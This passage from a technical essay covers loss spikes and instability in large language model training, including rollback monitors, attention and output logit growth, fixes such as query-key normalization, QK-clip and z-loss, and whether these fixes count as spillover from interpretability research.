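Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from the same year, had roughly 20 loss spikes. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the PaLM team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the roughly 200 to 500 batches of data that had triggered it. The spikes did not recur.

The skipped batches were apparently harmful only in combination with a particular state of the model. When the PaLM team trained on the same batches from a different, earlier checkpoint, the loss did not spike. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, an engineering guide, classifies the case the same way. Skipping the data could therefore work even though nothing was wrong with it, since changing either the batches or the model's state was enough to avoid the spike.

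Skipping batches may also only delay loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested this on a model with 162 million parameters, skipping every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restoring an earlier optimizer state, but the loss kept spiking later. The paper concludes that the instability lay in the weights and optimizer state, and that removing batches does not fix the cause. PaLM's training run fits this conclusion, since each restart prevented one spike but others followed at irregular intervals.

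Sometimes the data is at fault. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two loss spikes at the very beginning of a language model's training to sequences with hardly any variety, such as one token repeated throughout. It also describes sharp drops in the loss at regular intervals, 16 times in each phase of training. The developers' software had sorted the data by a code computed from each sequence, which put duplicates at the same place in each of the 16 parts of the dataset. The model had seen these sequences before, so it predicted them too well. The developers left the duplicates in because removing them from the prepared data would have been difficult. In both cases, they could find the cause in the data files without examining the network.

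When a run mixes several data sources, it helps to log the loss on each one separately. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* shows that when IDEFICS-80B, a model for images and text, was being trained, the loss sometimes spiked on both of its datasets and sometimes on only one.

### Telling harmful spikes from harmless ones

A restart discards good training along with bad, so developers now try to ignore spikes that will pass on their own. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant Group's report on its Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little damage, from wide ones, which can reduce benchmark scores to the level of guessing.

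When the loss spikes, Ling's training program discards the affected update and puts the data back into the pool for later. The program computes the loss on a batch before it changes the weights, so this wastes only one step. If the spike persists, the program lowers the learning rate for that step. Returning the data makes sense if PaLM's replay test is right, since the same batch may be harmless later.

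The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes an automatic monitor for a model with 70 billion parameters. The monitor looks at the last few steps and applies two conditions. Every loss in the window must exceed a lower threshold, which rules out a single bad step, and at least one must exceed a higher threshold, which rules out a mild but persistent rise. A sensitive version of the test only notifies the engineers. A stricter one restarts the run from

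restart step = (spike step ÷ checkpoint interval, rounded down) × checkpoint interval

The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and restarted if ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and one of them was above 1.2. These thresholds suit only one range of losses. The largest model's average loss rose from 0.88 at the end of its first pretraining phase to 1.10 at the start of the next only because the data mix had changed, so the team would have had to raise the thresholds to avoid false alarms.

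To count spikes after the fact, the K2 Team uses a measure that adapts to the run:

z = (loss − recent median loss) / (1.4826 × recent median deviation)

The median deviation is the typical distance of the loss from its median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The team uses medians because a few extreme values barely affect them, so a spike doesn't raise the baseline it is measured against. A step counts as a spike if z is above 5. In one K2-Horizon case, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. The usual fluctuation was about 0.012, so z was about 15. Training continued unaffected, which shows that a high z alone is a poor reason to restart.

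A much wider spike began at step 84,114. The loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The formula above would have restarted the run from step 84,000, but the checkpoint nearest to a spike may already be unstable. The run had reached step 84,547 before it resumed from about step 82,000, so the rollback discarded about 2,500 steps, or 85 billion tokens of training. The resumed run passed step 84,114 without a spike.

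Waiting too long to restart can waste more compute than restarting too often. *K2 Spike 2*, which describes a set of checkpoints released for study, reports that one spike in the first K2 model, a predecessor of K2-V2, lasted about 34 checkpoints before the developers restarted, and another lasted about 8. If they discarded both stretches, then by the time they had 186 good checkpoints they had lost about 42 others, or nearly a fifth of the compute used up to then.

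### What the K2-Horizon logs show

The K2 Team counted spikes the same way for all six K2-Horizon models, and included the stretches of training that it later discarded. Each episode in this table is one spike, however many steps it lasted.

| Pretraining run | Steps kept | Spike episodes kept | Spike episodes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) | Share of steps lost to rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
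| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 | 1.1–2.9% |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 | 0.04% |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 | 2.9–46% |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 | 0.5–3.1% |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 | 0.3–0.9% |
| Largest model, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 | 5–37% |
| Largest model, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 | 2.5–15% |

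*K2-Horizon* does not report the total number of discarded steps, so the last column gives limits calculated from the number of rollbacks and the depth of the deepest one. The team defines a rollback as rewinding a run by more than 250 steps. The low figure assumes that every rollback except the deepest was just over 250 steps, and the high figure assumes that all of them were as deep as the deepest. Across both phases of the largest model, the discarded steps made up between 4 and 27 percent of all the steps it ran. Preventing every rollback would therefore have given a compute multiplier of between 1.04x and 1.36x.

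The range is wide, and it leaves out restarts from the latest checkpoint, the team's standard response to a spike, which lost up to 250 steps each. The report describes three rollbacks individually, which rewound about 500, 2,500 and 3,500 steps. If these were typical, the share lost would be around 16 percent, though the team may well have chosen to describe the more dramatic ones. Of the 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike.

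The largest model had only three rollbacks in midtraining, when the learning rate was mostly lower. Midtraining is short, so the rollbacks still wasted about 4 or 5 percent of its steps.

In the logs, the 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate, but the smaller model had 226 spike episodes and the larger one had 33. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches and had 509 and 105 episodes, although the 7B model's learning rate was twice as high. If certain batches caused spikes by themselves, the models in each pair should have had similar numbers. *Research on Loss Spikes*, a researcher's notes on the subject, reports the opposite pattern in Ai2's OLMo 2 models, where larger models spiked more often.

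The timing of loss spikes seems to depend on the learning rate schedule. In K2-V2, whose learning rate fell gradually over the run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. In the 0.9B K2-Horizon model, 91 percent did. The other K2-Horizon models kept their peak learning rate until the end of pretraining, and only 43 to 67 percent of their spikes came that early. The K2 Team suspects the constant learning rate explains the difference, but it did not train the same model with both schedules.

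Part of the largest model's run in effect repeated PaLM's replay test by accident. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of ten attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within the next four steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without trouble. If the replays used the same data, as is likely, that data caused spikes after restarts from step 199,500 but not after the restart from step 196,000.

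But new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. Near step 200,520, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got past that point only after rolling back to step 200,000. The K2 Team deliberately left the monitor without a rule against such loops, because repeated failures at one step show an engineer that the checkpoint itself is suspect.

### Looking for a warning before the loss rises

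An early warning of a loss spike would let engineers lower the learning rate before any damage occurred. Most training programs already log the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, which seems a natural warning signal. According to *Research on Loss Spikes*, the OLMo 2 team observed that jumps in the gradient norm often came before loss spikes.

The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm gives useful warning of a loss spike. It modelled the chance that a spike would begin at each step from the norm over the preceding steps, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. A high norm 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference. In the last ten steps, each standard deviation above normal multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second, but by then the spike may already have started.

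Even this signal would be hard to act on. In the first phase, roughly one step in a thousand began a spike. When the norm is two standard deviations high, the chance rises about 3.6-fold, to one in 280, so an engineer who intervened every time would nearly always be responding to a false alarm. The OLMo 2 observation can still be true, because many spikes may follow a jump in the norm even if most jumps are not followed by a spike.

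Part of the problem may be that one number covers the whole network. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) notes that the developers of GLM, a language model from Tsinghua University, looked at layers separately and found that their spikes were usually caused by abnormal gradients in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. This is one of the clearer cases where looking inside a model helped locate the cause.

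Curvature may be a better signal of loss spikes than the gradient. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, a step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − (learning rate × curvature), the same factor that makes a document's influence fade in unrolling methods. When the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side.

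*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a two-weight model whose loss is ½(ab − 1)². The loss has a valley that is steep where one weight is large and gentlest where both are 1. From a steep starting point, with a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The overshooting then moves the weights to a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is 2.01, just below the stability limit of 2.11, and they settle there. A large model might recover from a narrow spike on its own in the same way.

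Adam complicates this because its running average of gradient sizes can lag behind the current gradients, which makes the steps too large for a while. *COPUS* observed loss spikes of this kind whenever a run moved to larger batches. The learning rate rose immediately, but Adam's average still reflected the old gradients, so the loss jumped for a few steps until the average caught up.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) therefore measured the curvature along the gradient after Adam's rescaling. In a model with about 10 million parameters, momentary readings were too noisy to predict spikes precisely, but sustained periods above the limit matched all seven spikes in the run. In a model with 187 million parameters, the paper examined one representative spike, and the measure crossed the limit as the spike began. A signal at the onset helps diagnose a spike but leaves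 little time to prevent it. Measuring curvature also takes extra computation, while the gradient norm takes almost none.

Shortening Adam's memory of past gradients made spikes less frequent in these experiments. The K2 Team used a much shorter memory than the default, but every K2-Horizon model still had spikes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem and excessive curvature as one candidate.

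Developers sometimes tolerate loss spikes. The team training Marin, an open model with 32 billion parameters, did so at first because the loss recovered quickly. Several people who saw the loss curve told the team the run was doomed, but others thought it would be fine. The team eventually stopped the spikes by changing how the model computes attention.

### Failures without a spike

Some runs fail without a sudden jump in the loss. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* shows several attempts to train a 104-billion-parameter model in which the loss drifted upwards. After each restart, the model made a little progress and then diverged again. A monitor that looks for large, abrupt rises may detect such a failure only after a long delay.

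A run can also stop learning without getting worse. The K2 Team had planned to reduce K2-V2's learning rate to zero. Near the end of pretraining, it noticed that the loss and the parameter norm, the overall size of the weights, had almost stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1 percent of its peak. In a parallel run that held the learning rate at 1 percent, the weights kept changing. The team suspects that the updates in the original run had become too small for the computer's number format to record, and it adopted 1 percent as the minimum. Loss normally flattens late in training, so the parameter norm was a useful additional signal, but the team needed the parallel run to see what difference the minimum made.

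Benchmarks can reveal faults that affect only one ability. When the K2 Team extended K2-V2 to texts of 128,000 tokens, the model's scores on long-text benchmarks suffered because a setting that controls how it represents positions in the text was too low. The scores recovered when the team raised the setting tenfold. But a low score can also come from a scoring error. K2-V2's results on school mathematics problems fluctuated partly because the model had started to format its answers differently and the scoring program misread them.

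Other drops remain unexplained. During midtraining, the scores of K2-Horizon's 3.7B model fell by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 15 on school mathematics, with no spike in the loss. At the next checkpoint the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop. Rolling back immediately would have discarded useful training, so it is safer to test a neighbouring checkpoint first.

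The random-seed bug in SmolLM3 was harder to catch because the benchmark scores kept improving. Hugging Face noticed it only by comparing the model with its predecessor. Nobody had a reason to compare the starting weights on different GPUs, though this quick check would probably have exposed the bug before the first training step.

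## From internal measurements to lasting stability fixes

A lasting fix changes the model or the optimizer so that the fault does not return, whereas a restart rescues the run only once. To find a lasting fix, researchers usually look for a quantity inside the network that keeps growing. This is often a logit, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability or a share.

### Attention logits that grow too large

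Each layer of a Transformer contains several attention heads, which let a token draw on information from earlier tokens. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another list, called a key, for each token it can look at. It compares them with

attention logit = (query · key) / √(number of entries in the query)

The softmax then converts the logits into shares of attention that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the logits grow tenfold, to 20, 10 and 0, the first token gets more than 99.99 percent. The other tokens then have almost no effect on the head's output, and small changes in the head's weights hardly alter the shares, so the problem is hard to correct through training.

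*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Dehghani and colleagues had this problem while training a vision model with 22 billion parameters. After seeing the attention logits grow, Dehghani's team added query-key normalization, which rescales every query and key to a standard size before the head compares them. Henry and colleagues had already published a technique by that name in 2020.

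Experiments at that size are expensive, so Wortsman and colleagues looked for the fault in small models and found that a high learning rate brings it out. They trained each model at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without normalization, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at 0.3. They summarised such results as

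learning rate sensitivity = average over learning rates of [min(final loss, starting loss) − best final loss]

For example, suppose the loss starts at 10, two runs end at 3.0 and 3.2, and a third diverges and is counted as ending at 10. The sensitivity is (0 + 0.2 + 7)/3 = 2.4. Query-key normalization greatly reduced sensitivity, so a badly chosen learning rate raises the final loss less.

The logits could have grown because queries and keys were getting larger or because they increasingly pointed in the same direction. Wortsman and colleagues found that size was responsible, and *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) found the same in later runs. Because a logit is based on the dot product of a query and a key, doubling both makes it four times as large. *QUEST* (2026) describes a vision model that crashed after about 20,000 steps as its queries, keys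 and logits grew together. It also shows that stability doesn't require normalizing both queries and keys.

Wortsman and colleagues then tried to predict a failure. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 at step 2,000 later diverged. They fitted a curve to the growth of this logit with model size and predicted that it would exceed 10,000 in a model with 4.8 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value. In a separate test, they artificially set the scale of the logits in a model with 10 million parameters. The loss got worse at a scale of around 1,000, and by 10,000 the model did worse than one without attention that predicts each token from the one before. This is good evidence that large logits do harm and are not just a symptom of another problem.

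Attention logits may also give an earlier warning than the gradient norm, which the K2 Team found of little use. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) describes a 124-million-parameter model without the usual normalization layers, whose attention logits rose sharply near step 6,750 while its activations still looked like those of stable models. But the researchers had deliberately made this model unstable, so the warning may be less clear in an ordinary run.

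Inspecting a model's weights can help locate the fault. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) describes training runs that diverged with FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention. Histograms showed that the query, key and value weights were spreading fastest in the model's second layer. As the gradient norm diverged, the query and key weights split into two clusters, but the value weights did not. The researchers reproduced the problem in an isolated simulation, where they could test remedies quickly. The divergence disappeared when they trained with normalized queries and keys.

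### Clipping the weights in Kimi K2

Query-key normalization does not suit models that use multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, explain that the normalization needs the full queries and keys, which these models never construct when running after training. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses this design and has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. It is unrelated to the K2 Team's models.

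Moonshot wanted to train Kimi K2 with Muon, an optimizer that reshapes each update to a table of weights to be about equally strong in every direction. Models learn more from each token with Muon than with AdamW. But in a medium-sized trial run, the attention logits quickly passed 1,000, according to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese commentary on the company's technical report. The team considered capping the logits but judged this insufficient because the products of queries and keys would still grow too large before the cap was applied, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025).

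The team instead invented QK-clip, which acts on the weights. After each training step, the program takes the largest attention logit that a head produced and computes

η = min(threshold / largest logit, 1)

The program then multiplies the head's query weights by η^α and its key weights by η^(1−α). Kimi describes α as a setting that balances the two. Suppose the threshold is 100, α is ½ and a head's largest logit is 400. Then η is 0.25, and the program halves both sets of weights, which brings the logit down to 100. It leaves heads below the threshold unchanged.

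*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. QK-clip acted on 12.7 percent of the heads at least once in the first 70,000 steps. After that, every head stayed below the threshold of 100, so QK-clip no longer acted. Nobody trained Kimi K2 without QK-clip, so the run doesn't show how many spikes the method prevented. The trial run is the main evidence that Muon needed QK-clip. Part of the benefit is indirect, since QK-clip let Moonshot use a more efficient optimizer at a size where that optimizer might otherwise have failed.

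Monitoring the logits takes very little compute because FlashAttention already tracks the largest logit in each row as it works. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model trained with Muon and QK-clip, says the developers saved the highest of these values for each head. This avoids recomputing the full table of attention logits, which FlashAttention never stores. Recomputing it would take an extra pass, and the compute needed would grow with the square of the text's length.

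Some forms of query-key normalization can also fail under Muon. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes such a failure in an experimental language model. The developers had copied the normalization used in Ai2's OLMo 3, which rescales the queries or keys of all heads in a layer together, and the logits of a few heads kept growing. To find the source, they compared matching baseline models trained with AdamW and with Muon, and the Muon baseline had the same problem. Normalizing each head separately solved it. They suggest that joint normalization limits only the heads' combined size, so one head can grow at the expense of the others, and that Muon's updates tie the heads together. They still used joint normalization in their main experiments so they could compare the results with OLMo 3.

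Anson and Aitchison proposed another remedy, which gives the query and key weights their own learning rates, chosen to limit how much the logits change at each step. This let them raise the learning rate for the whole network. The remedy worked better than other methods with latent attention and about as well as query-key normalization with ordinary attention.

Large logits can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. In 26 to 28 of its heads, logits exceeded the threshold of 100 that Moonshot used. When the researchers trained the model further, its largest logit changed by no more than 1 percent, so they concluded that QK-clip was unnecessary there. Applying Moonshot's threshold to this model would have changed heads that were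 not causing any problem.

### Output logits that drift

A language model's last layer produces one output logit for every token in its vocabulary. The PaLM team noticed that these logits could drift far from zero and destabilise training, and added a penalty called z-loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ × (log Z)²

Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the output logits, and λ is usually 0.0001. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual loss doesn't prevent such a shift. But the shift changes log Z by that number, and the penalty is λ(log Z)². When log Z is −10, the penalty is only 0.01, but at −100 the penalty is 1, a large addition to a loss of around 3.

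Wortsman and colleagues also reproduced this fault in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. At a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative towards the end of training. Z-loss prevented this. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also prevented it, but only in the larger models they tested. Z-loss still seems useful. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* cites recent tests by the Marin developers in which removing it made results substantially worse.

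The PaLM team had a measurement and a working remedy, but the cause became clear only later. The same paper credits Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) with tracing the drift to Adam. The gradient for a token's logit is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token was correct. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, which sum to zero. An ordinary gradient step therefore raises some logits and lowers others without changing their average.

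Adam upsets this balance because it divides each gradient by its usual size. If the usual sizes are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.05, the results are 1, −1 and 2, which add up to 2, so the average logit falls. The third size is small because that token is rare and its gradients have mostly been tiny. The same argument applies to the gradients of the weights, which are these numbers multiplied by the final activations. The average can drift a little at each step, and it drifts further in longer runs and at higher learning rates.

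With exact arithmetic, this drift would be harmless because it does not affect the probabilities. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* argues that the harm comes from rounding. Developers usually do most of the calculations in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight binary digits of each number. Neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. In the paper's example, two logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27 and 73 percent. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024, which BF16 rounds to the same value, −1,024, so the model gives each token a probability of 50 percent.

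To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times what is usually considered compute-optimal for that size. They did not use weight decay, which would have delayed the failure. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training, but then the loss in the run with the higher learning rate rose and never recovered. They call this a time-bomb spike. It is especially wasteful because it comes after most of the compute has been used.

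They tested the effect of precision on smaller models, with 28 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens. They changed only the number format of the output layer and counted how many of five runs with different random seeds failed late in training.

| Output layer | Learning rate 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0 of 5 |
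| 16-bit calculations, 32-bit stored weights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 16-bit throughout | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the runs that used 16 bits throughout also failed earlier than the mixed-precision runs. The output logits grew in the 32-bit runs too, but none of those runs failed. This is strong evidence that, at least in small models, logit growth makes runs fail because precision is limited.

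Rounding in the logits may not fully explain the failures, however. In another experiment, the researchers corrected a separate rounding error in the calculation of the loss and its gradients. With mixed precision, this prevented every failure within 16 billion tokens, even though the errors in the logits kept growing, but it only delayed the failures when training used 16 bits throughout.

The most direct remedy is to use 32 bits for the output layer, but this is slow and doubles the memory the logits use. The researchers proposed switching the optimizer for this layer alone from AdamW to SGD with momentum. SGD with momentum takes ordinary gradient steps using a running average of recent gradients, so it leaves the average logit unchanged. They compared it with z-loss and with μ-centering, which subtracts the average row from the output layer's weights after each step. All three prevented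 the late divergence and kept the rounding errors small.

The differences between the methods are clearer in a separate set of runs that were prone to sudden loss spikes. These are some of the final losses for models with 404 million parameters, with an asterisk where the loss spiked and did not recover:

| Method | Learning rate 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.295 | 11.125* | 16.731* | 28.241* |
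| μ-centering | 3.172 | 3.231 | 6.088* | 7.115* |
| z-loss | 3.161 | 3.249 | 7.266* | 6.588* |
| SGD with momentum for the output layer | 3.186 | 3.173 | 3.167 | 3.167 |

The new optimizer made much higher learning rates usable, which leaves a larger margin for error, but its best loss was no better than that of z-loss. When the output layer used 16 bits throughout, the model learned more slowly with the new optimizer than with the other remedies and ended with a noticeably higher loss. The researchers provoked these failures by raising the learning rate well above normal, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to large models trained in the usual way.

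In this study, skipping whole batches only postponed the sudden spikes. Ignoring the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest loss removed the major ones, but the model then learned less well. The text that triggered the spikes was not obviously bad. During one spike, the model had a loss of 610 on the single token that completed the word "Commandery". When the researchers replaced the preceding token, "Command", with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7.

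A small change to the architecture worked much better. The models that spiked had normalization layers without learnable scaling factors. When the researchers added these factors and repeated the training with five random seeds, the sudden spikes disappeared from all five runs. The paper doesn't explain why the factors help, and many current models already have them.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

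Most large language models have a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at the first token or at punctuation marks. Many attention heads also direct much of their attention to these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks, regardless of what the tokens mean. The huge activations make it harder to run a model in a low-precision format.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two are connected. In Llama 2 7B, one early block adds enormous values to a few entries in a token's list of activations. Later blocks add their results to the same list, so the values persist until a block near the end cancels them.

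Before each attention layer uses the list, a normalization layer rescales it to a fixed overall size. For example, a list with the four entries 3,000, 1, −2 and 0.5 becomes roughly 2, 0.0007, −0.0013 and 0.0003. A different token with the values 3,000, −1.5, 0.7 and 2 also becomes 2 followed by three numbers close to zero. The two tokens then have practically the same key, and heads can use that key as a default target for attention when the earlier text contains nothing useful.

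Sun and colleagues tested this account by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in this table measures how common attention sinks are across the model's heads.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
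| Squashing each activation separately instead of normalizing | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each head, computed from current activations | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Massive activations and attention sinks can occur separately. Extra normalization removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks, while training only on later positions reduced the sinks but made the largest activation ten times larger.

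A gate multiplies a head's output by a number, so it can reduce that output when it isn't needed. Attention sinks almost disappeared when the model could compute this number from its current activations, but a fixed gate had little effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses sinks to switch heads off when it has no other way to.

Qiu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team had already shown in 2025 that gated attention reduces both sinks and massive activations. The underlying idea dates to 2023, when Bondarenko and colleagues proposed removing extreme activations by making it easier for attention heads to do nothing. The diagnosis therefore came partly before the fix, and experiments by Sun and colleagues later showed which property of the gate matters.

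Gating did not make the model noticeably better at predicting text in these experiments, but it should make the model easier to run at low precision. Sun and colleagues did not test whether gating makes training less likely to diverge or allows a higher learning rate. Extra normalization lowered perplexity from 10.1 to 9.8, half the improvement from doubling the training data. But they report no error bars, and doubling the learning rate alone lowered perplexity to 10.0.

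A well-trained model can have a high sink ratio, so a developer who saw only the ratio could mistake the model for a faulty one. The ratio rose to 63.3 percent when the researchers trained the model on twice as much data, and it fell when they chose a poor learning rate.

### What a blind sweep would have found

Developers could also look for stable settings without measuring anything inside the network. They would train many small models with different architectures and learning rates, then keep whatever gave the lowest loss.

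| Fix | When the diagnosis came | Benefit shown |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key normalization | Before the fix | Avoided divergence and higher usable learning rates |
| QK-clip | Before the fix | Avoided logit growth, which made Muon usable |
| Z-loss | Symptom before, cause after | Avoided divergence and higher usable learning rates |
| SGD for the output layer | Before the fix | Avoided late divergence and higher usable learning rates |
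| Learnable scaling factors | No full diagnosis | Fewer sudden loss spikes |
| Gated attention | Partly before, confirmed after | Smaller activations, with perplexity almost unchanged |

A sweep would easily have found some of these fixes. Learnable scaling factors are a standard option, and anyone who compared models with and without them at a high learning rate would have seen the difference. In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues tried query-key normalization on each head separately and on a whole layer, and found that the per-head version worked better. The explanation involving Muon came three years later. A sweep would also have shown that weight decay helps and that a lower learning rate avoids many failures, though setting it too low slows training.

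A sweep of small, short runs might have missed faults that appear only in large models or long runs. When the quantization researchers trained their 28-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, the runs ended before any serious trouble appeared, but at the same learning rate, training on 16 billion tokens diverged. A developer who relied on the short runs would have chosen settings that fail later. Small models without query-key normalization also train well at ordinary learning rates. Including very high learning rates in the sweep would expose their instability, but developers have a good reason to test those rates only because Wortsman and colleagues showed that the resulting failures resemble those of large models.

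QK-clip is harder to find by trial and error because it depends on the logits themselves and isn't among the usual settings. A sweep over separate learning rates for the query and key weights might still have reached a similar result. Trial and error could also have passed over gated attention, because a developer who looked only at perplexity would have preferred the extra normalization.

Chance is another problem for sweeps. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* reports four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed, and two of them diverged. If a developer had changed a setting between two such runs, they could easily have credited the change with stability that came from the seed. Measuring the logits as well gives developers a second way to check whether a fix works as intended.

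Measurements can also reveal a problem with a setting that nobody has thought to vary. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that gradients shrank toward 10⁻⁸ as models and learning rates grew. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size plus ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero and defaults to 10⁻⁸. If the usual size is also 10⁻⁸, ε doubles the divisor and halves the step, so the model learns too slowly. They lowered ε to 10⁻¹⁵ in a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3, and the final loss improved. A sweep over ε would have found the same improvement, but most developers leave ε at its default.

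## Whether the gains count as spillover from interpretability

Most of the lasting stability fixes began when someone measured a quantity inside a network. Someone who worries that interpretability research speeds up AI development could count nearly all of these fixes as evidence, while someone who doesn't could count none, because they would be applying different tests. People debating the question often treat the two tests as one.

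### Kind, origin and counterfactual

A tool counts as interpretability if it explains a model's internal computation or what caused that computation. A sparse autoencoder qualifies, and so does an influence function, because it estimates which training examples caused a behaviour. A monitor that restarts a run when the loss crosses a threshold does not qualify, since it would work just as well for an engineer who knew nothing about the network.

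A gain passes the test of origin if it came from research done for understanding or safety. A method can pass without being interpretability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into usable chatbots, came largely from safety researchers, but it doesn't explain what happens inside a network. Work that examines a model's internals can also fail the test, as when Meta's engineers looked at OPT's activations to choose restart points, because their aim was to finish the training run.

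The counterfactual test is whether developers would have had the gain just as soon without interpretability research. If a safety team publishes a trick that a training team would have found eight months later, the spillover is eight months' use of the trick, however good it is. We can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so the evidence is indirect, such as whether an older version of the idea existed and whether a simpler method works about as well.

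A gain counts as capability spillover only if it passes the tests of origin and counterfactual. The test of kind then determines whether the spillover came from interpretability or from another part of safety research. Spillover also requires a gain in general capability or training efficiency, which the last column of this table covers.

| Tool | Kind | Origin | Counterfactual | General gain so far |
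|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-based selection | Passes | Mixed | Doubtful | Yes, in small models |
| Concept-based data repair | Passes | Passes | Passes for faults that a text search would miss | Little, mostly better behaviour |
| Z-loss | Partly passes | Fails | Fails | Yes, more stable training |
| Query-key normalization | Partly passes | Fails | Fails | Yes, more stable training |
| Rollback monitoring | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes, less wasted compute |
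| Mechanistic Data Attribution | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | None shown |

Influence-based selection is the hardest case to classify. Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning to explain predictions, and Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used them to study how language models generalise. The gains came from DsDm, MATES and PDS, which used some of the mathematics from research aimed at understanding models but set out from the start to improve training data.

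Developers might well have achieved these gains without interpretability research. Someone could think of the one-step training test in MATES without any theory of influence, and PDS takes its equations from control theory. A developer who only removed near-duplicates would have done nearly as well as MATES.

Z-loss and query-key normalization are easier to classify. Both came from teams trying to stop their own large training runs from failing. Wortsman and colleagues later explained much about these failures, so one could argue that their work was research for understanding. But if every study that explains a training failure counts, most of machine learning engineering passes the test of origin, and "spillover" no longer means a side effect. The same goes for gated attention, whose early versions came from people trying to remove extreme activations.

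Concept-based data repair more clearly counts as spillover from interpretability. Anthropic used an interpretability tool to find the malformed data behind Claude's Russian answers, and a word search would have been a poor way to find it. The repair made the model a better product, though probably no better at mathematics. Goodfire's reward shaping likewise made models safer but not more capable. Of everything in the table, Mechanistic Data Attribution has the strongest claim to be interpretability, but making induction heads form faster did not make the models better overall.

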